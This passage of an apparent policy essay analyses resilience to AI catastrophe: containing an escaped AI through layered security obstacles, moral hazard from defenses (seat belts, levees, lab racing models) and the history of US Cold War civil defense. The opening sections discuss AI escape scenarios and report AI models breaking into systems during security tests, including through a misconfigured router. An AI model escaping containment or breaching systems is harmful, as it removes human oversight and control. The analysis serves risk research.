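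Gruetzemacher sorts these measures into three classes by severity. The mildest affect no more than one data center. Leaders should use a class of measures once the harm from the AI is about as large as the harm the measures would do.

The evidence so far concerns only the mildest class of catastrophe. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. Most of them used basic methods, such as logging in with exposed passwords. These incidents show that test environments don't always contain AI models, but not whether anyone could contain a capable AI that had spread across several countries.

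Gruetzemacher's boldest claim is that security engineering can move some cases from impossible to withstand to extremely costly, by leaving an escaped AI with only methods that might fail. Whether this holds against more capable systems depends on how greater capability changes the chance that those methods fail.

Suppose that an AI has to get past several independent obstacles without failing at any of them.

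| Chance of getting past each obstacle | Chance of getting past 5 | Chance of getting past 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Doubling the number of obstacles makes escape about thirty times less likely for the weakest AI, but only slightly less likely for the strongest. Security engineering is therefore most useful against an AI that is dangerous but still makes mistakes. The first AI to try to escape may well be like this, though a later one might not be.

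The physical and mathematical limits that Gruetzemacher relies on are meant to keep some of these chances at zero, however clever the AI is. For example, no program can close a switch that a person has physically removed. But a mathematical guarantee covers only the design, and people can still make mistakes when they build it. Security specialists helped build AISI's simulated network and the NCSC helped review its design, yet a misconfigured router let the AI models reach protected systems by an unintended route. Gruetzemacher's examples also assume that systems that are secure today would stay secure against a superintelligence.

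The claim is therefore most convincing for a few simple physical controls that people can inspect and test, such as a manual cutoff at a power station, and much less convincing for an entire economy full of robots and networked machines. Physical controls also do little about slow capture, in which the cutoff works but nobody dares to use it. The dependence that Pendleton and colleagues describe in power and transport would make that reluctance more likely.

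Toner doesn't expect adaptation buffers to solve this problem either, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. But her distinction between the best models and fixed levels of capability suggests that prevention has an advantage here. Restrictions on misuse weaken as a capability gets cheaper, whereas a loss of control would probably begin with one of the most advanced models, which only a few companies can build, few enough for governments to watch. That advantage lasts until the capabilities an AI needs to escape also become cheap. If cheaper models keep trailing the best ones by as little as they did in 2026, that could happen less than a year after the first model has those capabilities.

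## Whether protection makes people less careful

A driver with a seat belt may drive faster, and a government with a stockpile of vaccines may worry less about dangerous research. Economists have studied this effect, called moral hazard, for half a century, mostly in insurance and road safety. Whether their results are a reason against building resilience to AI catastrophe depends partly on how much less careful people would have to become to cancel the benefit.

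### The break-even point

Good defenses reduce the damage a catastrophe would do, so a government that has them might reasonably spend less on prevention. If the defenses cut every loss by a fraction *r*, the combined effect is a net harm only if the lower spending raises the probability of catastrophe by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *r*).

That limit is too generous for many defenses, which do nothing against the worst catastrophes, such as an AI that permanently takes power. Let *w* be the share of the expected loss, *E*, that comes from catastrophes a society could survive. If resilience cuts only those losses, the expected loss becomes

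*wE*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *w*)*E* = *E*(1 − *rw*)

If people then grow careless enough to multiply the probability of every catastrophe by *m*, the expected loss is *mE*(1 − *rw*). That is more than the original *E* if

*m* > 1/(1 − *rw*)

Suppose again that there is a 10 percent chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, and that defenses would halve the deaths, so *r* is 0.5. The break-even point then depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone, an outcome these defenses could not prevent.

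| Chance of extinction | Survivable share of expected deaths (*w*) | Rise in all probabilities that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.2 | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | About 0.012 | 0.6% |

If *w* is zero, any rise does net harm. But the formula assumes that people become less careful about every kind of catastrophe, and they might not. A vaccine stockpile could make officials less careful about AI models with virology knowledge, but no less careful about AI systems that might escape control. If only the survivable disasters become more likely, their probability has to double before these defenses do net harm, even when *w* is 0.2.

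### When protection rewards care

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways of dealing with a risk besides buying insurance. Self-protection lowers the probability of a loss, and self-insurance lowers its size. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter 2024), a survey of later research, gives burglar alarms and vaccination as examples of self-protection. A sprinkler that limits fire damage is self-insurance. In these terms, preventing an AI catastrophe is self-protection, and most resilience is self-insurance.

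Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, but insurance and self-protection can be complements. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) calls the second result surprising, since one would expect insured people to take less care. It can happen because an insurer that can see how careful a customer is can charge less for more care. If the insurer can't see it, moral hazard is likely, as the blog Healthcare Economist explains. Ehrlich and Yong Yin, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*, thought such rewards for care were unlikely in typical health insurance, where premiums depend on the whole community's costs.

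Insurance could make an AI company more or less careful, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose a company with $3 billion in assets could cause $10 billion of damage, and $60 million of extra testing would cut the yearly chance of this from 2 to 1 percent. Without insurance, the company can lose at most its $3 billion, so the testing is worth only $30 million to it. Now suppose the law requires it to insure the full $10 billion, at a premium equal to the expected loss. Testing then cuts the premium from $200 million to $100 million, so the company pays for it. But if the insurer charges every AI company the same premium, testing saves the company nothing, and it has even less reason to test than it had without insurance.

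*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes compulsory insurance of this kind, in the expectation that insurers would enforce minimum safeguards against catastrophes. Insurers would have to tell careful companies from careless ones, which would be hard without any record of past catastrophes.

Public resilience is like free insurance for AI developers. A company doesn't pay more tax when its models increase the need for a vaccine stockpile, so the stockpile gives it no reason to be careful. A government could change this by charging each developer for public defenses according to the risk it adds, if the government could measure that risk.

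Resilience can also directly make prevention more useful when defenses can cope with one outbreak but not several, though the effect is smaller than it sounds. Suppose attacks come at random through the year, defenses completely stop an outbreak if it is the only one, and two or more overwhelm them. The table shows the average number of damaging outbreaks a safeguard would prevent each year by halving the number of attacks.

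| Attacks expected per year | Outbreaks prevented without defenses | Outbreaks prevented with defenses |
|---|---|---|
| 4, halved to 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2, halved to 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1, halved to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

The defenses raise the value of the safeguard by about a tenth while attacks are frequent, but lower it once attacks are rare, because the defenses would then stop most of the outbreaks even without the safeguard.

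### Seat belts and racing drivers

The best-known evidence that protection makes people less careful comes from cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to install seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, tougher windshields and energy-absorbing steering columns (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman (1975) found signs in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* that drivers had responded by taking more risks.

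Peltzman told Chicago Booth Review (2016) that his research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the safety devices, compared it with the actual rate, and found no benefit. With other factors held constant, the rules seemed to have caused more accidents. Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars had offset the gains for those inside. If he is right, the carelessness of protected people mostly hurt unprotected ones, and countries with weak defenses against AI misuse could likewise be harmed by the carelessness of better-protected countries.

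Other researchers disputed the result. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) noted that several studies had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) applied Peltzman's model to richer data and found little or no offsetting. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.

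According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most tests have found at least some offsetting, but those tests used aggregate data, such as national totals, which can't show whether the drivers whose cars became safer were the ones who started driving worse. The fairest reading is that protection made drivers somewhat less careful but the rules still saved lives.

An increase in carelessness that leaves car safety devices worthwhile could still cancel the benefit of AI resilience. If the devices halve the chance that a crash kills someone, and drivers respond by crashing 20 percent more often, deaths still fall by 40 percent. But when *w* is 0.2, a rise of only 11 percent cancels the benefit of AI resilience, so a 20 percent rise would more than cancel it, provided that the carelessness extends to catastrophes nobody could recover from.

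Racing drivers seem to compensate for safer cars much more than ordinary drivers do. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safer cars left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in their chance of dying once an accident had happened. Those changes are the closest equivalent to resilience in the research on driving, since they affect the damage from an accident and not the chance of having one.

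Hedlund, who reviewed the research in 2000, concluded that people compensate for safety measures by taking more risks in some settings but not in others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) lists the four factors that Hedlund thought decisive: whether people can see the safety measure, how much they think it helps, whether they have a motive to change their behavior, and how much control they have. A racing driver, for example, has more motive than a commuter to drive a safer car faster, because the racer gains a place and the commuter gains only a few minutes.

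By these criteria, most pandemic defenses should have little effect on the public. Few people know whether anyone is monitoring their wastewater, and those who do would gain little by being less careful. Masks are easy to see, but in the Bangladeshi villages where Abaluck and colleagues promoted them, physical distancing became slightly more common. AI companies are much more like racing drivers. They would know about new defenses, they have a strong motive to move faster, and they decide when to release their models.

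### Building behind levees

People respond differently to levees, by building more houses on the land behind them, which now floods less often. If a levee halves the number of floods but the amount of property behind it doubles, the expected damage is the same as before. Similarly, a hospital that trusts its backup systems might connect more of its equipment to AI. A failure would then do more damage, even if nobody in the hospital had been careless in the usual sense.

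Researchers have long described this "levee effect" but rarely measured it. The post *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* describes a study that compared urban growth before and after levee construction, and presents it as one of the first attempts to measure the effect.

A false sense of security is also hard to separate from other causes. Olivehurst, a California town with a history of flooding, grew quickly as builders extended its levees between 2004 and 2011. But the town was under population pressure anyway, and after officials recertified the levees, homeowners no longer had to buy flood insurance. Flood insurance had given buyers a reason to consider the risk, as Ehrlich and Becker's theory would suggest, and ending the requirement removed that reason.

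Some of the extra risk behind levees comes from their effect on floodwater rather than from residents' behavior, so it should not be counted as moral hazard. Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling residual flood risk behind levees, Upper Mississippi River, USA*, simulated floods in a levee system covering 459 square kilometers. They found that the levees prevented at least $51.1 million of damage a year, mostly to farming, but also pushed floodwater higher. The risk of damage rose for a third of the homes behind the levees, according to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*.

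### Whether defenses weaken public support for prevention

Climate policy, which is divided between cutting emissions and adapting to warming, is a closer comparison with the politics of AI. News of adaptation might reassure people, so that they see less need to cut emissions, or it might make the danger seem more real, so that they see more need.

*Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015) tested this with news articles about an irrigation technology. One version said that it made farms more efficient, another that it reduced emissions, and a third that it made farms less vulnerable to drought. Political moderates who read about drought rated climate change as a higher priority than those who read the other versions, and were more willing to subsidize the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce this result.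 Neither experiment gave any sign that discussing adaptation lowers support for cutting emissions.

In a separate experiment, people who had first answered questions about adapting to climate change were more willing than others to cut their own emissions, for example by flying less. The researchers thought the questions had made the threat feel closer.

Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is a harder test because it sounds like a substitute for cutting emissions. In an experiment with about 340,000 Facebook users, mentioning geoengineering didn't change people's willingness to support a large environmental nonprofit, except in some cases with extreme messengers and framings. In a laboratory game about avoiding a shared disaster, players who had the option of geoengineering spent more on cutting emissions, on average, than players without it.

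These results are fairly strong evidence that telling people about a defense does not make them complacent, but much weaker evidence about what happens over years, as defenses become familiar and interest groups use them in arguments. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* calls solar geoengineering's crowding out of emissions cuts "clearly real" and expects vested interests to use the technology as an excuse. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, replies that stopping the research would itself add to the risks.

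Neither side can settle the matter from history. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* points out that nobody can observe a world in which governments focused less on adaptation, so nobody knows whether they would have cut emissions faster.

One survey experiment is about AI, though it concerns the welfare of AI systems rather than catastrophes. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a company whose largest model had feelings. Some learned that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, some learned that it had none, and the rest heard nothing about safeguards. Participants then rated their support for the project from −2 to 2.

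| What people learned | AI researchers' average support | Public's average support |
|---|---|---|
| There are safeguards | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Nothing about safeguards | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| There are no safeguards | −0.60 | −0.70 |

Hearing about safeguards did not significantly change support, but hearing that there were none reduced it sharply. People may have assumed that a company would have some safeguards. If they also assume that some defenses exist against pandemics and cyberattacks, building defenses would reassure them less than critics fear, and publicizing the lack of defenses could increase demand for prevention.

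### Whether AI developers would take less care

The public mostly influences AI risk through politics, but developers decide directly how much to test a model and when to release it. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how a developer could respond to safety work by other people. A lab chooses how capable to make its AI, *C*, after others have done an amount of safety work, *S*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The lab values success at *C* + *k* and catastrophe at zero, where *k* is how much it prefers having no AI to a catastrophe. It therefore maximizes

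e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

The lab's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, if *S* is larger than *k*. With *k* at 1 and *S* at 2, the lab chooses a capability of 1 and has a 61 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If others double their safety work to 4, the lab raises capability to 3, and the chance drops to 47 percent. The extra safety work has made catastrophe more likely, although the lab is better off by its own standards.

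The post doesn't model resilience, but it is easy to add. If defenses make a catastrophe less bad for the lab by *d*, the lab acts as if *k* had fallen by *d*. In the first case, if the lab believes defenses would halve its loss (*d* = 0.5), the chance of catastrophe rises from 39 to 53 percent, or by about a third. If the defenses really did halve every loss, the expected loss would still fall, because the chance of catastrophe would have to double to cancel the benefit.

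Suppose instead that the defenses halve only the survivable fifth of the loss. A lab that understood this would set *d* at 0.1, and the chance of catastrophe would rise by about 8 percent, still under the 11 percent limit. A lab that wrongly believed the defenses halved the whole loss would raise the chance by a third and do net harm. In this model, the harm comes from overconfidence in the defenses, which is a reason to test them and publish the results even when they are disappointing.

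Compensation can happen only if a lab is holding back out of fear. A reader of the post objected that AI companies were already going about as fast as they could, so better safety would not speed them up. The reply was that there wasn't much restraint yet, but there might be once AI became more dangerous, and compensation would then be stronger. The post gives one possible current example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models more reliable and may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones. But the post's author did not know whether compensation was a large or small effect for AI.

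For defenses to change a lab's behavior in this way, the lab must also bear the loss itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms of AI fall on third parties. Under current US law, according to an article in Noema, developers are liable only if they omitted a well-established precaution that the victims can prove would have prevented the harm. A company that would never have to pay for a pandemic has no financial reason to fear one, so a vaccine gives it no financial reason to be less careful. Stricter liability would make companies more careful, but it would also give them more reason to relax as defenses improved, because they would owe less in damages for a smaller disaster.

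Competition makes companies even less careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, and finds that the supplier may invest too little in safety because other firms capture part of the benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs take 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent when they race and about 4 percent under the rule.

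Most of that gap comes from the contest for first place. Gan assumed the racing speed and then calculated how strong the contest must be to explain it, so the figures illustrate a mechanism but do not measure it. Still, each lab in this model loses only its own stake in a catastrophe. Defenses that preserved the labs' businesses would therefore make speed less risky for them, but defenses that protected only the public would not affect their choices.

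Modeling Cooperation, a group that built a web app to explore a similar model, adds that risk compensation can happen without competition, but competition often makes it worse. Risk compensation in Formula One is consistent with this.

### Direct evidence from AI

No study has measured whether AI companies, voters or governments take less care over AI catastrophes once a society is better defended. The closest is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), an online experiment in which pairs of people played companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything.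 The chance of a setback for a winner who always chose the unsafe option was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Players for whom that chance was 60 percent were not significantly less careful than those for whom it was 90 percent. Moral hazard predicts that they would have been, because lowering the chance is a bit like giving players protection. Players often chose the unsafe option even when it was most dangerous, and they paid more attention to each other than to the danger. In one analysis of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one, and players who fell behind tended to take more risks.

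This is weak evidence that protection matters less than competition. The players were not AI executives, and the stakes were small. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The findings about opponents came from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. The players also seemed to choose the unsafe option more often when the maximum risk was only 10 percent, so a very strong defense might still make people less careful.

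Developers' own safety arguments could provide better evidence. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer might show that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low enough. It mentions that developers could also argue that society has become robust enough for a model to be safe on balance even if some people misuse it, and its risk model would let them include the effect of better defenses. A developer that did this honestly might be right to loosen a safeguard, but one that counted defenses that existed only on paper would repeat the overconfident lab's mistake. If developers publish their safety cases from before and after the new US rules on DNA screening take full effect, researchers could check whether any of them used the rules to justify weaker safeguards.

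## What Cold War civil defense programs built and why they shrank

During the Cold War, the United States spent decades preparing for a nuclear war that it was also trying to prevent. Laboratory games and surveys can't show the effects of such a long effort. Prevention then mostly meant deterrence, so critics of civil defense worried that shelters might take money from the bombers and missiles meant to deter an attack. They also worried that shelters might get the public used to the idea of nuclear war. Both worries resemble today's concerns about preparing for an AI catastrophe.

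### Three plans in six years

President Truman created the Federal Civil Defense Administration in December 1950, during the Korean War. According to Blanchard (1986), *American Civil Defense 1945–1984*, a history for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the agency asked Congress for $403 million, including $250 million for shelters, but couldn't say what the shelter money would buy or how many lives it would save. Congress approved a total of $31.75 million. Blanchard adds that the agency's director had guessed aloud that complete protection would cost $300 billion, and that opponents cited that figure for years to argue that anything cheaper was pointless.

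The new hydrogen bombs were so destructive that President Eisenhower's civil defense chief gave up on sheltering people in cities and planned to evacuate them instead. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated about 7,000 square miles with fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts down after a nuclear explosion. Evacuees on open roads would have had no protection from it. One plan was to dig trenches along the highways and cover them with tarpaper. By 1956 the civil defense agency had returned to shelters, this time against fallout, at an estimated cost of $32 billion.

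Each of these reversals was a reasonable response to a new weapon, but they made civil defense look foolish. Defenses against AI misuse could become outdated just as quickly, especially in cybersecurity. General defenses such as clean air and respirators should stay useful longer.

### The Gaither report

Eisenhower asked a panel of experts to study the $32 billion proposal. The panel's report, named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither Jr., reached the president in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The panel gave priority to strengthening American missiles and bombers. It also recommended nationwide fallout shelters, at a cost of about $25 billion, and said it knew of no other defense likely to save more lives for the money. It advised against building blast shelters, which have to withstand the explosion itself, until more research was done.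 The full text of the report is in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976).

The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*, from early 1958, records the cabinet's arguments about shelters. Leo Hoegh, the new head of civil defense, said that they might save 50 million people. Sheltering the whole population would cost about $125 a person, the price of a year's car insurance. Hardly anyone else wanted the full program. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought that a nation that dug itself shelters would lose its will to retaliate. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy doubted that city people, who paid most of the taxes, would pay for shelters that couldn't save them from a direct hit. Vice President Nixon predicted that Congress would turn the program into "a fantastic boondoggle".

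Eisenhower's objection was more basic. He said that even if shelters cut deaths by 35 percent, the country would be completely destroyed, and there would be "no way of living" with casualties on that scale. He declined to fund the shelters, and later that year his administration announced a policy of urging property owners to build their own.

### Shelters as insurance

John F. Kennedy was the first president to put real effort into civil defense. In May 1961 he told Congress that it could not deter an attack, and that a country with strong retaliatory forces would not need it for deterrence. He called it "insurance which we could never forgive ourselves for foregoing" because deterrence assumes rational opponents, and a war could also start by accident or miscalculation.

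Carl Kaysen, a White House aide who worked on the plan, said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Kennedy wanted a "reasonable" program, meaning one that the country could afford, that would leave it better off, and that would not make war more likely. Blast shelters failed this test because they would have cost $50 billion to $100 billion, when the entire federal budget was under $100 billion a year. Kaysen and his colleagues recommended using the basements and inner rooms of existing large buildings.

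On July 25, during a crisis over Berlin, Kennedy argued for civil defense on television and asked for $207.6 million. Congress approved the full amount, which it had never done before for a civil defense request.

The money paid for a nationwide search for fallout shelters. According to a Department of Defense brochure (1963), by that November more than 600 architectural and engineering firms had surveyed buildings, caves, mines and tunnels and found fallout protection for 104 million people, over half the population. Most of it was in the middle floors and inner rooms of tall buildings. Officials had put up signs marking shelters with room for 54 million people and delivered at least some supplies for 26 million, though Blanchard counts only 14 million stocked spaces. The supplies for each person cost $2.42 and included 10,000 calories of biscuits and similar food and 14 quarts of water,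 or about 700 calories and one quart a day for two weeks.

The survey was cheap because most of the protection already existed and nobody had counted it. Some resilience to AI may also already exist uncounted. A utility might find, for example, that half of its substations still have working manual controls.

The same brochure shows costs rising quickly after that. Fallout shelters for everyone would cost $2.35 billion, or $48 for each life saved in a heavy attack, which implies about 49 million lives saved. Adding blast shelters in 100 cities would raise the total to $18.75 billion and the average cost per life saved to $255, which implies about 74 million. The extra $16.4 billion would save about 25 million more people, at roughly $670 each. That is still very little to spend to save a life, but the department was trying to win votes for a shelter bill, and its figures assumed that nine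 in ten people would reach a shelter.

### What Congress gave

For fiscal 1963 the administration asked for $695 million. Of that, $495 million was for new programs that required legislation, mainly payments to schools, hospitals and other nonprofit institutions that built public shelters. Congress didn't pass the legislation. It appropriated $113 million and later added $15 million. *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981), another history written for FEMA, lists the sums for every year from 1951 to 1980.

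| Fiscal year | Requested (millions) | Granted (millions) | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | $403.0 | $31.8 | 8% |
| 1958 | $130.0 | $39.3 | 30% |
| 1962, Kennedy's Berlin request | $207.6 | $207.6 | 100% |
| 1963, before the supplement | $695.0 | $113.0 | 16% |
| 1965 | $358.0 | $105.2 | 29% |
| 1969 | $77.3 | $60.5 | 78% |
| 1980 | $108.6 | $100.0 | 92% |

Congress granted a larger share of presidents' civil defense funding requests in later years, mainly because the requests had become small. Adjusted for inflation, the 1980 budget was less than a seventh of the 1962 budget.

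Congress came close to approving the shelter payments in 1963. Steuart Pittman, the program's director, won over an initially hostile House subcommittee by answering its objections during months of hearings, and the House passed the bill that September. Senator Henry Jackson wanted a sign that the new president, Lyndon Johnson, supported it. Pittman telephoned the White House from outside the hearing room just before the decision but got no answer. Jackson shelved the bill in March 1964, Pittman resigned, and spending began a long decline. By the early 1970s the government had run out of supplies for the shelters and stopped stocking them.

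### Why support collapsed

Many officials came to think that shelters would work but make no important difference. In the Pentagon's heavier simulated attacks, fallout shelters raised the number of survivors from 60 million to 110 million, out of a population of 210 million. Harold Brown, then secretary of the Air Force, told Congress in 1966 that the value of cutting American casualties from 120 million to 60 million was "somewhat questionable" (quoted in Kiser's 1986 essay for the US Army War College, *Crisis Relocation and Nuclear Deterrence*). Judged by expected deaths, Brown's view is hard to understand. It makes more sense if he, like Eisenhower, thought that the country could not recover in either case. People who expect AI to cause an irrecoverable catastrophe reason similarly about vaccines and food stores.

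Others doubted that people would use the shelters properly. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, accepted that engineers could strengthen basements and install ventilation. But he did not believe that the public would know where to go, or that anyone would replace the food before it spoiled. Kaysen later decided that Wiesner had been right.

Private shelters also led to an argument over who would get in, which Robey (2017) describes in *The Atomic American*, a history of how citizens responded to the nuclear threat. In August 1961 *Time* magazine quoted a Chicago man who planned to mount a machine gun at his hatch to keep the neighbors out. A month later, in an episode of *The Twilight Zone*, a doctor locked his neighbors out of his shelter, and they turned on one another before learning that the alarm was false. City tenants had no yard to dig in and lived nearest the likely targets.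 The economist John Kenneth Galbraith complained to Kennedy that the policy would save Republicans in the suburbs and sacrifice Democrats in the cities.

Few families built home shelters. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Fear of Fallout* (2014) cites an estimate of 200,000 by 1965, or one for every 266 households. A Detroit company that put shelters in its new houses struggled to sell them until it began calling the shelters wine cellars.

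Civil defense also met organized protest. From 1955, police arrested pacifists and others who refused to take cover in the annual air-raid drills. In 1959 two mothers in New York, Mary Sharmat and Janice Smith, joined the protest and began recruiting other parents in playgrounds and schools. As many as 2,000 people defied the city's drill the following year, some of them with children, tricycles and playpens, which made the police reluctant to arrest them. But protest can't be the main reason civil defense lacked money. Congress had cut the civil defense request by more than two-thirds every year from fiscal 1951 to 1954, before any of these protests, and it approved Kennedy's Berlin request in full in 1961, the year after the New York demonstration.

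International crises explain the budgets better. In September 1961 the House Committee on Government Operations welcomed a surge of public interest that seemed "more substantial and enduring" than any before (*New Civil Defense Program*, 1961). By early 1962 the Berlin crisis was over and the interest had gone. The Cuban missile crisis that October revived it long enough for Pittman to get his hearings. Funding also needed approval from a House subcommittee chaired by Albert Thomas, who considered corner drugstores an adequate stockpile of medical supplies and announced "We're not building any fallout shelters, period" after the House passed the shelter bill.

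### Kennedy's retreat

The response to Kennedy's television speech alarmed him. People dug up their backyards, companies sold dubious equipment, and newspapers ran stories about armed families defending their shelters. Kaysen recalled that the public was "very jumpy" and that this cooled the president's enthusiasm. Kennedy had meant to sign a pamphlet telling every household what to do, but decided it was too frightening to carry his name and left it to his defense secretary, Robert McNamara. At a budget meeting after Thanksgiving, Robert Kennedy gave a passionate speech about every citizen's duty to build a shelter, and the president quickly cut him off.

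Kennedy stopped promoting civil defense publicly, but his $695 million request, made after that meeting, was more than three times as large as the previous one. Members of Congress noticed his silence and took it as a sign that he no longer cared much about civil defense.

AI resilience could face the same difficulty. A government that talks about engineered pandemics may frighten people, but if it prepares quietly, there may be nobody to defend the budget. Still, part of the alarm in 1961 came from telling families to protect themselves, which made safety depend on what each household could afford and set neighbors against one another. Cleaner air in schools and faster vaccines protect people without making them decide whom to keep out of a shelter.

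### Evacuation again

In 1975, under President Ford, the Pentagon began planning for "crisis relocation", which meant moving people out of likely target areas during a crisis, before any attack. President Carter made relocation planning part of national policy in 1978, but the next civil defense budget was the smallest ever, adjusted for inflation. The Reagan administration proposed a more ambitious seven-year program costing $4.2 billion and requested $252 million for fiscal 1983 as the first installment.

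One plan would have sent 45,400 residents of Fairfax County, near Washington, on a five-hour drive to Greenbrier County in West Virginia. The arrivals would have more than doubled the county's population. They were supposed to bring tents, food and medicine, because nobody had set any aside for them. (Greenbrier County did have a secret, well-stocked bunker, but it was for members of Congress.)

Local governments would have to carry out such plans, and Kiser reports that numerous community groups demanded that theirs refuse. Opponents argued that relocation was useless and that it was part of a strategy for fighting nuclear wars. A Pentagon official, T. K. Jones, hurt the program by saying in 1982 that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it". The House Appropriations Committee said that it wanted better civil defense but didn't believe relocation would work,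 and Congress gave Reagan $147.8 million.

### Whether civil defense took money from deterrent forces

Civil defense appropriations were far too small to matter. In 1958 the government spent about $40 billion on the military, and Congress gave civil defense $39.3 million, about a tenth of one percent of that. Kennedy's $207.6 million, the largest appropriation in Yoshpe's table, would have been about half of one percent of 1958 military spending. Appropriations from 1951 to 1980 totaled roughly $2.5 billion, not adjusted for inflation, which is a tenth of what the Gaither panel wanted for shelters alone and a little over three weeks of military spending at the 1958 rate.

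The shelter program the panel wanted would have competed with the military for money. It would have cost $22.5 billion over five years, or $4.5 billion a year, about 11 percent of the military budget. At the 1958 meeting, budget officials showed that the country could afford the panel's most urgent military measures and still run a surplus, but that adding shelters would produce a deficit of $19 billion over five years. McElroy and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the resources to go to offensive forces and air defense, and they won. The *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*, written for the Carter administration two decades later, describes the same priorities, with deterrence first and civil defense as insurance.

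Congress never funded a large civil defense program, so the Cold War is not evidence that a large resilience program would leave prevention unharmed. When money was tight, the people in charge of prevention had more influence than those in charge of civil defense. Deterrence had the armed forces and a large industry behind it, whereas alignment research and AI regulation have no comparable backers. AI resilience might even have stronger backers than they do, since some AI companies now pay for it.

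McNamara was under pressure to build an expensive missile defense system that he didn't want. He insisted that a national shelter system had to come first, but did little to get one through Congress. Blanchard raises the possibility that McNamara used his support for shelters, a cheap form of protection, to help block the missile system.

### Whether it made nuclear war acceptable

The sociologist Guy Oakes argued in *The Imaginary War* (1994) that Washington used civil defense to persuade Americans to support nuclear deterrence, not to protect them. It did so, in his account, by teaching them that they could survive a war if they stayed calm and followed instructions. The political scientist Andrew Grossman broadly agreed that the program served foreign policy. Robey objects that neither shows how ordinary people responded, and describes a public that argued back from the start.

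Officials' private statements only partly support Oakes's theory that they valued civil defense mainly as a way to win support for deterrence. Dulles opposed a large shelter program because he thought it would weaken that support by showing the public that the government lacked faith in its own deterrent. Kaysen remembered that Kennedy thought nuclear war very unlikely but not impossible, and felt obliged to do anything sensible that might save lives. Oakes's theory fits the cheap films, drills and leaflets of the early 1950s better than it fits the shelter programs, since leaflets could reassure people without protecting anyone.

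Whatever its purpose, civil defense doesn't seem to have reconciled many people to nuclear war. By the early 1960s, according to Robey, growing numbers of Americans rejected both civil defense and the idea that deterrence would keep them safe. Drills and shelter plans made nuclear war easier to picture and gave opponents a time and place to protest against it. The National Interest's *America's Nuclear War Survival Plan if Russia Attacked* (2018) quotes Spurgeon Keeney, a planner who worked on the Gaither report and found the experience "extremely disturbing". He came to think that life in the shelters would require a garrison state, and that a nuclear war would destroy American society even if the shelters saved lives.

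This is evidence against the fear that preparing for a catastrophe makes people accept it, and it is consistent with the experiment in which questions about adapting to climate change made the threat feel closer. But most Americans neither built shelters nor protested. During New York's 1961 drill, a civil defense warden at the Radio Corporation of America's headquarters told several floors of staff to keep working and stay away from the windows so that nobody would notice. According to Kiser, polls appeared to show that a large majority favored adequate civil defense, with a small but vocal opposition. Fear of nuclear war also didn't stop the government from building more weapons. Civil defense may have helped create a protest movement without changing the policy the movement opposed.

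### Switzerland's building code

Switzerland got much further by requiring builders to put shelters in new buildings. By the 1980s, more than 80 percent of the population had immediate access to one, according to The National Interest.

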